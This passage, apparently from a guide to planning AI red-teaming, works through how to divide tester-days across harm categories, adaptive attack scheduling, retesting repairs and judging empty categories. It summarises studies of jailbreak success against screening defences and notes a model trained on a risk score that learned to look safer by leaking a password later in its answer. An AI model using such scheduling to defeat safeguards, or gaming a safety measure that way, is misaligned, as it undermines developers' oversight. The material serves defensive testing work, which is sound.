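Neyman allocation did worse than random sampling with some signals, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Finding more failures also didn't always make the estimate worse. For technical debt, a method that chose riskier tests more often, but still at random, found 85 to 89 failures compared with 80 for random sampling, with about the same estimation error. Asgari and colleagues studied ordinary classification errors, with no attacker involved, so the differences may not be the same size in red-teaming.

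### Reducing expected loss

A developer preparing a release usually cares most about the harm that will remain after repairs. Against a fixed attacker, the expected loss per attack is the sum, over all categories, of attack share times exposure. Let ℓ be a category's contribution to this sum before testing. If each tester-day reduces vulnerability at the rate r, the contribution after x days is

ℓ × exp(−r x)

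and one more day saves about

r × ℓ × exp(−r x)

Suppose the last day in one category saves 0.3 and the last day in another saves 0.2. The planner can reduce the total loss by moving a day from the category that saves 0.2 to the one that saves 0.3. Each extra day in a category saves less than the one before, so such moves narrow the gap, and they stop helping when the savings are equal. In the best division, then, the last day in every funded category saves the same expected loss. Call that common saving λ. The number of days for a funded category is

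x = ln(rℓ / λ) / r

and the planner adjusts λ until the days add up to the budget.

A category gets nothing if even its first day would save less than λ. That day saves about rℓ, which can be too small because the category has a low stake, few attacks or little vulnerability, or because repairs are slow. If repairs cannot reduce the vulnerability below some floor, only the loss above the floor counts towards ℓ. Golany and colleagues' rule of concentrating on the best sites follows from the same reasoning, because the defender has no reason to spread out when each unit of effort has the same effect.

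### The 60 tester-days

In the running example, the starting expected losses are 16 for A, help with cyberattacks (0.2 × 80); 12 for B, prompt injection through documents (0.3 × 40); and 10 for C, abusive text (0.5 × 20), for a total of 38. Because r is 0.05 in every category, categories with equal savings on the last day also have equal remaining losses.

The planner can find the division by adding days gradually. The first 5.8 days go to A and reduce its expected loss from 16 to 12, the same as B's. The next 7.3 days are split between A and B and reduce each one's expected loss to 10. At that point C also becomes worth testing, so the remaining 47 days are split equally among all three. This gives A about 25.0 days, B 19.3 and C 15.7, and reduces the total expected loss to 13.7.

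| Way of dividing 60 days | A | B | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal saving on the last day | 25.0 | 19.3 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| Equal division | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| In proportion to starting exposure | 34.3 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| In proportion to attack share | 12 | 18 | 30 | 15.9 |

Equal division is only 2 percent worse than the best division, mainly because attack share falls as exposure rises in this example, which makes the starting expected losses much closer together than the exposures. Small departures from the best division also add very little to the total expected loss, because the decrease in one category nearly offsets the increase in another.

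When r is the same everywhere and every category gets some effort, the loss under equal division divided by the lowest possible loss equals the arithmetic mean of the starting expected losses divided by their geometric mean. Here the ratio is 12.67 / 12.43, or about 1.02. It doesn't depend on the budget, so with more days, the more careful division would not reduce the loss by a larger percentage relative to equal division.

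Dividing the budget in proportion to exposure or attack share does worse than dividing it equally, because exposure doesn't reflect how rarely attackers seek help with cyberattacks, and attack share doesn't reflect how little harm most abusive text does.

### When equal division does badly

Now suppose the attack shares of A and C are swapped, so that half of all attacks seek help with cyberattacks and a fifth seek abusive text. The starting expected losses become 40 for A, 12 for B and 4 for C. Equal division leaves a total expected loss of 20.6. The best division gives A 42 days, B 18 and C none, and leaves 13.8, a third less. C gets no days because its first day would reduce the expected loss by only 0.20, while the last day spent on A or B reduces it by 0.24.

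Differences in the speed of repair can also make equal division wasteful. With the original attack shares, suppose each day on prompt injection (B) removes only 1 percent of the remaining vulnerability (r = 0.01). B still has the second-highest starting expected loss, but it now gets no days. A gets about 35 and C about 25, for an expected loss of 17.6, compared with 19.4 under equal division. Most of the remaining loss comes from B, so the developer should probably look for another way to reduce it, such as limiting what the assistant can do after reading a document.

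If a category has a set-up period in which testing doesn't reduce expected loss, the planner should find the best division of the budget with the category and the best without it, then compare their expected losses. Comparing only the reduction from the first day of testing would mean never funding such a category. If C needed five days of set-up in the original example, funding it would still be better, with an expected loss of 14.9 compared with 16.2 without it. If set-up took more than about ten days, it would be better to leave C out.

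### Uncertain attack shares

The attack share is often the least reliable input, and a planner who trusts a wrong estimate can do worse than one who divides the days equally. The table below compares four divisions under the original attack shares and again with the shares of A and C swapped.

| Division (days for A, B, C) | Loss with original shares | Loss with A and C exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (20, 20, 20) | 14.0 | 20.6 |
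| Best for original shares (25, 19, 16) | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| Best for exchanged shares (42, 18, 0) | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| Best for the average of the two (35, 18, 7) | 14.7 | 14.7 |

If both sets of shares seem equally likely, the planner should average them and then apply the rule, because the expected loss rises in proportion to each share. The resulting loss is within about 1 of the lowest possible in both cases. Dividing the budget equally risks a loss of 20.6, although it may seem more cautious.

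## Moving effort between categories as results come in

So far the planner has divided the budget before testing, using estimates that may be wrong. Test results can correct the estimates of initial vulnerability, days per finding and the effect of each repair. The planner still relies on earlier judgements of the stake and of how often real attackers use a category, because testing doesn't measure either.

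### Exploring and exploiting

If the first few trials in a category fail, the planner can move the testers to a category where attacks succeed. The team will find more successful attacks, but it may miss serious weaknesses in the first category. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. Playing the machine with the best record is exploiting, and playing another one to learn about it is exploring. In red-teaming, each machine is an attack category and each payout is a successful attack.

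*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains why always choosing the option with the best record can go badly wrong. Suppose one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a second in 400 of 1,000 and a third in two of five. A gambler who follows the best record will stay with the first option forever. It makes sense to ignore the second, which is almost certainly worse, but five trials are too few to rule out the third, which may be the best.

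A common fix is to spend a fixed fraction of trials on options picked at random, but this is as likely to test the hopeless second option as the promising third. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, instead picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. In the example, the first option has about an 82 percent chance of getting the next trial, the third has about 18 percent, and the second has almost none.

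### Thompson sampling by hand

The planner represents what the team knows about each category's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it gets narrower as the two parameters grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which suits a planner who has no idea what the rate is. Before each trial, the planner takes three steps:

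1. Draw a random success rate from each category's distribution.
2. Test the category with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that category's α if the attack succeeds, or to its β if the attack fails.

The three trials below use invented draws for help with cyberattacks (A), prompt injection through documents (B) and abusive text (C). Each category starts at Beta(1, 1).

| Trial | Draws for A, B, C | Tested | Result | New distribution | New mean |
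|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.48 | A | Success | A: Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.71, 0.30 | B | Failure | B: Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.45 | A | Failure | A: Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 |

The probability of getting the fourth trial is now 40 percent for A, 17 percent for B and 43 percent for C. A and C have the same mean, but nobody has tested C yet, so its rate is more likely than A's to be very high or very low.

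Human testers can't switch categories after every attempt, so the planner can use these probabilities to divide a longer block of work. For example, the next ten days might be split into four for A, two for B and four for C. The planner then updates the distributions when the block ends.

A planner with earlier results can use them to set the starting distributions instead of beginning with a flat curve. If the planner trusts the running example's initial vulnerabilities about as much as ten trials, the starting distributions are Beta(8, 2) for A, Beta(5, 5) for B and Beta(8, 2) for C. If the planner trusted them as much as a hundred trials, A would start at Beta(80, 20), and the plan would respond much more slowly to new results.

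The draws above favour the category with the highest success rate, which isn't necessarily the one where testing prevents the most harm. To reduce the expected loss from fixed attackers, the planner can multiply each draw by the category's attack share, its stake and its speed of repair, r. The product estimates how much loss the next day of testing in that category would prevent. This is the same rule used to divide the 60 days in advance, except that the estimates now improve as testers work.

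### After a repair

Thompson sampling assumes that success rates stay constant, but the purpose of red-teaming is to lower them. If attacks in category A succeed in 30 of 40 trials, a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes Beta(31, 11), with a mean of 0.74. If a repair then cuts the true rate to 0.2 and the planner keeps adding to the old counts, the mean will take about 71 more trials to fall to 0.4, and testers will spend many of those trials on a problem engineers have largely solved.

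Russo and colleagues suggest two ways to handle changing success rates. The planner can ignore results older than some number of trials, or discount the old counts slightly at every trial so that each distribution drifts back towards its starting point. In their simulation, where the rates drifted continually, discounting by 1 percent per trial clearly worked better than not discounting. But a repair is a sudden change on a known date, so it's simpler to restart the counts for every category it affects. Discounting is more useful for gradual, unannounced changes.

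### A trial of the method on airline tasks

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) measured how much a team can gain by moving effort. It used 70 tasks from a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline customers, and 824 recorded trials of an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A second copy of GPT-4o played the customer. Nobody attacked the agent, so the failures were ordinary mistakes in which it took the wrong actions or left the bookings in the wrong state.

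Each task had a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that the agent could not reverse. The aim was to find failures with the highest total impact. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed recorded trials, revealing one of a task's recorded results each time a rule selected that task. They repeated this 30 times with the results in different orders and compared each rule with an oracle that had advance access to every result. The table gives each rule's total as a percentage of the oracle's.

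| Rule for choosing the next task | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling, weighted by impact | 81.8 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| The same, with task features | 86.1 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

With 50 trials, the best version of Thompson sampling recovered more than three times as much as uniform allocation, partly because it spent less than 3 percent of its budget on the 24 of 70 tasks that never failed in any recorded trial. Uniform allocation spent a third of its budget on those tasks.

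Most of this gain doesn't require Thompson sampling, though. The second rule, which a planner could apply in a spreadsheet, recovered 82.1 percent. It multiplies each task's impact by its failure rate so far and picks the task with the highest product nine times in ten. The task features, such as whether a task involves a payment, added about four points because results on one task could inform guesses about untried tasks. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the simple rule at 300 trials, but all the adaptive rules were nearly equal at 700, when few recorded trials were left to choose from.

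### Repeated failures and new weaknesses

The airline study counted another failure on the same task as a new gain. That is reasonable for measuring an agent's reliability, but a red team wants to find distinct weaknesses. Engineers learn little when a red team finds a weakness they already know about.

This makes the 86.1 percent less impressive for red-teaming. The oracle scored 250 points in 50 trials by finding 50 failures with an impact of 5, counting any repeats. Judging by the costs that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report, uniform allocation found about 22 failures and the best version of Thompson sampling about 44. Uniform allocation tried 50 different tasks, so its failures were all on different tasks. Thompson sampling's 44 could have come from far fewer tasks, because each task had between 6 and 17 recorded trials. A team that cared only about how many different tasks fail might therefore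 have done better with uniform allocation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also caution that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) develops a rule that counts only new discoveries. The work was motivated by an electricity grid with more than 100,000 possible faults and only minutes to simulate them. The rule estimates the chance that the next trial will find something new by dividing the number of items found exactly once by the number of trials.

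Suppose a team has run 100 trials on insults and 100 on dangerous medical advice. The insult trials produced 50 successes, all from four weaknesses that testers found many times each. The medical trials produced ten successes from six weaknesses, four of which testers found only once. The estimated chance of finding a new weakness is zero for insults and 4 percent for medical advice, so the team should move to medical advice even though its success rate is much lower.

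Bubeck and colleagues add a bonus for categories with few trials, where the estimate is unreliable. With the constant from their proof, the bonus in this example would be about 1.1, which is larger than any probability and would outweigh the difference between 0 and 4 percent. A small team would need a much smaller constant. The estimate also assumes that each trial is a random draw, but human testers usually try not to repeat themselves. This produces more one-time findings and makes a category look less explored than it is.

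The possible saving over uniform testing is still considerable. Bubeck and colleagues derive it for very large, equal-sized categories that do not overlap, in which every possible attack is equally likely to come up. If 50, 10 and 2 percent of the attacks in three such categories work, and the team tests until the chance of a new discovery is below 1 percent in each, uniform testing takes about 70 percent longer than the best strategy. Mistakes also matter less than in an ordinary bandit problem, because the weaknesses a team passes over now are still there to find later.

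### When past results mislead

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how far a team should trust results from earlier tests. The researchers made up to five attempts on each harmful request, drawing from a fixed library of 30 attacks and stopping at the first success. They tested three models without added defences, then one of them, GPT-5.2, with each of three defences. They compared a fixed ranking based on past success rates with three alternatives: Thompson sampling, which started from the past rates and used feedback from earlier requests; a ranking by GPT-4o for each request; and a combination of GPT-4o's guidance and feedback.

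Each percentage below is the share of requests on which at least one of the five attempts against GPT-5.2 succeeded. The defence in the last column is a separate model that screens for harmful content.

| Way of ordering the attacks | No added defence | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking from past results | 77.0 | 19.0 |
| Past results and feedback | 77.6 | 25.4 |
| Past results and model guidance | 79.0 | 28.0 |
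| All three | 79.8 | 34.6 |

Without a defence, past results were a good guide, and the other signals added less than three points. With screening, the fixed ranking succeeded on only 19 percent of requests. Part of that fall reflects real protection, since no ordering came close to the original 77 percent. But the combined method reached 34.6 percent with the same attacks and number of attempts, so a team that kept its old ranking would have considerably overestimated the defence.

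Feedback can also make results worse when the fixed ranking is already very good. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed ranking succeeded on the first attempt 92 percent of the time and Thompson sampling 86 percent, because random draws sometimes put a weaker attack first. Against the screening defence, Thompson sampling's results also varied by seven points depending on the order of the requests. Adding guidance reduced the variation to one point, but ranking the attacks then used slightly more tokens than carrying them out.

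The study schedules attack methods rather than harm categories, so it can help testers decide what to try first within a category, but it can't help a planner decide how many days to give that category.

A team can also choose how much to explore. Researchers at the bank Capital One built a system that learns which combinations of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 attack methods work against a given model. One setting controls how strongly it favours broad coverage over areas where attacks keep succeeding, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. Over 10,000 trials, the system more than doubled the success rate of random combinations and found a wider range of requests that worked. However, the successful attacks were of kinds already documented in the source collection, so even a setting that favours exploration searches only the material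 supplied to the system.

The Capital One team relied mainly on an automated judge, which can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Such errors matter more when the planner shifts effort toward categories with higher success rates. If attacks in a category truly succeed 2 percent of the time, but the judge wrongly counts 10 percent of the failures as successes, the apparent rate is nearly 12 percent. The planner would then prefer that category to one with a true rate of 10 percent and no judging errors. It's worth having a person check some of the reported successes before moving many days of work to a category.

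### Keeping a minimum in every category

A rule that shifts trials toward categories where attacks succeed can almost completely abandon a difficult category. Suppose a team has 300 trials and uses Thompson sampling to choose between attempts to get insults, which it knows succeed half the time, and attempts to get help with poisons, whose success rate has a Beta(1, 1) prior. After k poison failures in a row, the probability that the next trial goes to poisons is (1/2)^(k+1). If every poison trial fails, reaching the first takes two trials on average, reaching the second takes four more, and reaching the seventh takes 128 more, for a total of 254, so the team would finish with about seven poison trials. If the true success rate is 2 percent, there is an 87 percent chance that all seven would fail.

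Multiplying the draws by the stake protects grave categories but can cause testers to neglect minor ones. In the running example, C's stake is 25, so its product can never exceed 25. A's stake is 100, so C can win only if A's draw is below 0.25. With A at Beta(8, 2), that has less than a one in 9,000 chance of happening. Testers would ignore abusive text until repairs had greatly reduced A's success rate, even though half of all attacks seek abusive text.

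The remedy is to guarantee each category a minimum share of the trials. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues proposed this in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) for uses like online advertising, where an algorithm that maximises revenue might show an advertisement mostly to men. Before each trial, the planner checks whether any category has fallen behind its minimum share. If so, testers work on the one furthest behind. Otherwise, the planner follows Thompson sampling or any other learning rule. With three categories, each minimum must be below one third.

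This method keeps every category at its minimum throughout testing, apart from rounding down to a whole number of trials. This helps if the developer brings the release forward, because a team that had left its difficult categories until last might never reach them.

A 5 percent minimum would give poisons 15 trials instead of about seven. Each of the eight extra trials would produce 0.48 fewer expected successes than a trial on insults, for a total loss of only about four out of nearly 150. But if the true success rate were 2 percent, there would be only a 26 percent chance of seeing a success in 15 trials, so a team that worries about rare successes needs a larger minimum.

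A minimum also protects against mistaken attack shares, which test results can't correct. With the attack shares of A and C swapped, the best division of the 60 days gave abusive text no days. Guaranteeing it six days raises the expected loss from 13.8 to 14.3 if the swapped shares are right. If the original shares are right, the guarantee lowers the expected loss from 16.8 to 15.4.

Set-up time should not count toward the minimum. If a category needs set-up, the planner should schedule its testing in one block so that testers don't have to rebuild the environment.

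### How long it takes to clear a category

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how long a team must keep testing and repairing before no weakness remains. Their simplest result concerns a fixed number of weaknesses, N, and rests on three conditions:

- In every round, testers have a probability of at least e of finding each weakness that is still open.
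- Engineers close every weakness that testers find before the next round.
- No later change reopens a weakness.

Each weakness then has a probability of at most (1 − e)^t of surviving t rounds. The probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

probability that any weakness remains ≤ N(1 − e)^t

With ten weaknesses and e = 0.05, this falls below 5 percent after 104 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler formula, ln(N/δ) / e, where δ is the acceptable probability that something remains. It is slightly more cautious and gives 106 rounds.

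| Weaknesses | Chance of finding each, per round | Rounds for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 106 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 212 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 530 |

If the number of weaknesses, N, is ten times larger, the search needs less than 50 percent more rounds, but halving e, the chance of finding each weakness, doubles the rounds needed. A rough estimate of N is therefore enough to use the formula, but a wrong value of e will make the answer useless.

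If each tester-day in the running example is one round and each category has ten weaknesses, spending all 60 days on one category would still leave up to a 46 percent chance that at least one weakness remained. After 20 days, the upper bound on that chance exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. If testers find each weakness independently with exactly a 5 percent chance per day, the probability that at least one remains after 20 days is about 99 percent. Those 20 days still reduce exposure by nearly two thirds, and reducing exposure is probably a more realistic goal than clearing the category.

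If the ten weaknesses have only two underlying causes, and fixing each cause closes every weakness it produces, N is effectively 2 and the number of rounds needed falls to 74. This assumes that testers have at least a 5 percent chance per round of finding each cause.

The condition on discovery is the hardest to satisfy, because e has to hold even for the weakness that is hardest to find. In the earlier mixture of weaknesses with discovery rates of 0.09 and 0.01, the formula requires e = 0.01, so ten weaknesses take 530 rounds instead of the 106 that the average rate would give. If no tester would ever think to look for a particular weakness, e is zero and no amount of testing meets the condition.

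Moving effort can also violate the condition. Majumdar and Chavan show that a weakness will eventually be found and closed if its chances of discovery in successive rounds add up without limit. That guarantee is lost if testers visit a category so rarely that the total stays finite. Thompson sampling never completely rules out testing a category, but in the example with insults and poisons, the wait for the next poison trial doubles after every failure. If every poison trial failed, reaching 106 of them would take about 10³² trials in total, compared with about 2,120 if poisons had a minimum share of 5 percent.

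The result also assumes that the list of weaknesses is fixed, but longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that even if the list keeps growing and some weakness is always open, a team can eventually close each one that stays discoverable.

### Whether repairs work and last

To account for failed repairs, Majumdar and Chavan multiply e by the probability that a repair works. When half of all repairs work, ten weaknesses with e = 0.05 take 212 rounds instead of 106. The team will still finish if it can keep trying and failed repairs do not reopen older weaknesses.

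Repairs that don't last are a more serious problem. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's safety training. Suppose that in each round, each closed weakness has a 1 percent chance of reopening, and testers have a 5 percent chance of finding and closing each open one. In the long run, a sixth of the weaknesses will be open on average. With ten weaknesses, there will be an 84 percent chance that at least one is open at any given time, and running more rounds won't lower it.

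Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of confirmed attacks and checking that every update still blocks all of them. The collection should also contain harmless requests that the system must accept, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.

One retest of each attack isn't enough for a model whose answers vary. If an attack still works 10 percent of the time after a repair, a single retest has a 90 percent chance of missing it. It takes 29 retests to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Retesting 50 attacks this way takes 1,450 attempts after every update. Automated tools can run most of them, but the planner should set aside part of the budget for retesting before assigning the rest to new testing.

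## Judging what has been covered

Retests only show whether known attacks still work. The planner also has to decide what to conclude from a category in which testers found little or nothing. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get help with poisons and every one fails. The system may be safe, the testers may not have been good enough to find a flaw, or they may have tried 300 versions of much the same attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

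### Checks on an empty category

A planner can measure the testers' skill by planting weaknesses and counting how many they find. For example, engineers could give the testers a copy of the system with ten earlier repairs removed. If the testers find nine of the ten, they have about a 10 percent chance of missing a real weakness of similar difficulty, so finding nothing in a category is fairly good evidence that it is safe. If they find only two, that chance is 80 percent, and finding nothing is very weak evidence.

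It's best to plant several kinds of weakness, because the miss rate can differ between them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar exercise on the automatic checks that guard software written by AI agents. The researchers planted 61 defects of six kinds, and the checks missed 14, or 23 percent. That overall rate would have been misleading for some kinds of defect, because the checks caught all 44 forged proofs and translation faults but missed all seven tests that could never fail. After the researchers improved the checks, none of the 14 got through.

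A second team that works independently can catch what the first one missed. If the first team finds eight weaknesses and the second finds six, including four of the same ones, the second team has found half of what the first team found. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 12 in total, and the two teams together have found ten. The estimate of 12 is too low if both teams think alike, because they will overlook the same weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. The planner should therefore vary some of these for the second team.

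To check for near-copies, someone can group the attempts by idea and count the ideas instead of the prompts. It also helps to exclude people who weren't really attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters against jailbreaks, counts red-team queries only from users for whom the filter refused more than 5 percent of queries, since others may have joined the programme for other reasons.

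False alarms from an automated judge can also hide the fact that a category has no real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool whose reported jailbreaks were mostly refusals that quoted the harmful request. The paper estimates that if 5 percent of attempts really succeed, six out of seven successes reported by simple text-matching judges are false.

For an empty category, missed successes matter more. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared an automated judge with one person's ratings of 200 responses. The judge caught 76 percent of the responses the person counted as failures. A planner who relies on such a judge should have a person read some of the answers it passed.

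### The rule of three

Even if the testers and the judge are good, a run of failed attempts can rule out only fairly high success rates. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

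If 300 attempts all fail, the statistical rule of three lets the planner say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent per attempt. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if it is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

| Failed attempts by testers | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance of success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
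|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To be 95 percent confident that an attacker has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the team needs 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. Human testers can't make that many attempts in most categories, so a developer may get more protection from limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make, for example by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

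The upper bound on the attack success rate weakens further if the judge misses successful attacks. If it detects only 76 percent of them, 300 recorded failures give an upper bound of 1.3 percent.

### Why red-team attempts are not random draws

The rule of three requires independent attempts, but testers often build on one idea at a time. If the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and each idea works either in nearly every wording or in none, the team has run only ten independent tests. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work is then 26 percent, which is too high to give much reassurance.

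Testers also choose attacks they expect to work, so their success rate isn't the failure rate for any known population of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red-teaming.

The resulting bound can be too high or too low. If skilled testers tried their 300 most promising attacks, the success rate of ordinary users is probably well below 1 percent. But a real attacker who knows a better method may have a much higher rate, and one who learns from each refusal will succeed more often over time.

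Eshra and colleagues keep the probability meaningful by fixing the population of prompts before they search. Their method generates random prompts by a set rule, then works towards rare failures in stages. If 10 percent of prompts reach the first level of severity, 10 percent of those reach the second and 30 percent of those reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They studied wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, and caution that their probabilities do not measure how often it would happen in actual use.

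Trying each prompt only once can also be misleading, because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6 percent of the requests produced something harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74 percent did so at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

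### Estimating what remains unseen

If a category has produced some findings, the planner can estimate what remains unseen by dividing the number of weaknesses found exactly once by the number of attempts. Bubeck and colleagues use this rule, now called the Good-Turing estimate, to choose where to search next. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

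Suppose testers make 200 attempts at prompt injection through documents. Thirty succeed and reveal 12 weaknesses: six found once, three found twice and three found six times each. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is about 6/200, or 3 percent. A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates the number of weaknesses still unseen as the square of the number found once, divided by twice the number found twice. Here that gives 6² / (2 × 3) = 6, so at least six probably remain.

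These are rough estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate, which holds for N independent draws from the same source. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

With 200 attempts, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within 36 percentage points of the true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 attempts. The actual error is usually far smaller than this worst-case bound, but a planner shouldn't treat an estimate of 3 percent as meaningfully different from one of 4 percent.

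The estimate also depends on what counts as the same weakness. If someone mistakenly records a weakness that testers found six times as six separate ones, the number of one-time findings rises from six to 12 and the estimate doubles. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to model-generated text, treats its results as upper bounds because its sorting method counts some paraphrases as new items.

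If testers have found no successful attacks in a category, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, however poor the testing was. The planner can instead apply the estimate to the kinds of attack tried. If 300 failed attempts include 60 kinds of attack that testers tried only once, the next attempt has about a 20 percent chance of being a new kind, so the team still has ideas to explore. If testers tried only three kinds once, the team has nearly run out of ideas, and more days with the same people will add little. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) suggests a stricter version for machine-learning systems, which counts a kind of input as a blind spot until it has appeared some minimum number of times.

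The estimate's main limitation against an attacker is that it applies only to the next attempt by the same testers. If nobody on the team speaks Zulu, the estimate leaves out weaknesses that appear only in Zulu. An attacker can look for those weaknesses, so a low estimate is a reason to try different testers or methods before stopping.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A failed attempt is more informative if the team knows how close it came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. For each prompt, the paper measures the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will produce the harmful output. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one among many more prompts.

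The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). At high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In the table's invented example, a team has measured the first two rows and used the line to predict the others.

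| How rare the prompt is | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |

With each tenfold increase in a prompt's rarity, the logarithm of its probability of producing a harmful answer moves a third of the way to zero. A team that tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answers, but it could predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce one about once in 60 tries.

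Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

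The team also tested whether its forecasts could help allocate a red-teaming budget. To find the single most effective attack prompt, it could generate prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote better prompts but cost 10 to 100 times as much in the experiment. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the team's forecasts identified the better generator 63 percent of the time. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54 percent of the time, and guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

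That is a small gain, although many of the mistakes mattered little because the two generators would have done about equally well. When their true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time. The experiment compared ways of generating attacks on the same target behaviour, so it provides little evidence about how to divide days between categories with different stakes. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

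### Later work on rare failures

This assumption about the source of prompts matters a great deal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen when a small test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, users try to extract a password from a model. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a later set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the small test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If the scores of those prompts carry no information about the optimised attacks, no method of extending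 the line can reveal them. Likewise, a red team that has never tried an attack method can't learn about it from its other results if those results carry no information about it.

They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. But they warn that a model trained to improve a risk score may learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They found no such leaks in a separate check of two larger models, and they recommend that developers run similar checks with measurements they did not use in training.

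Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to calculate how often the original model would give them. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as repeated questioning, and can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer's own red team may have but outside testers usually lack. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise proposes using more precise estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. But better measurements will not reveal a kind of attack that is missing from the tests, and Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

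### Which clean prompts to test again

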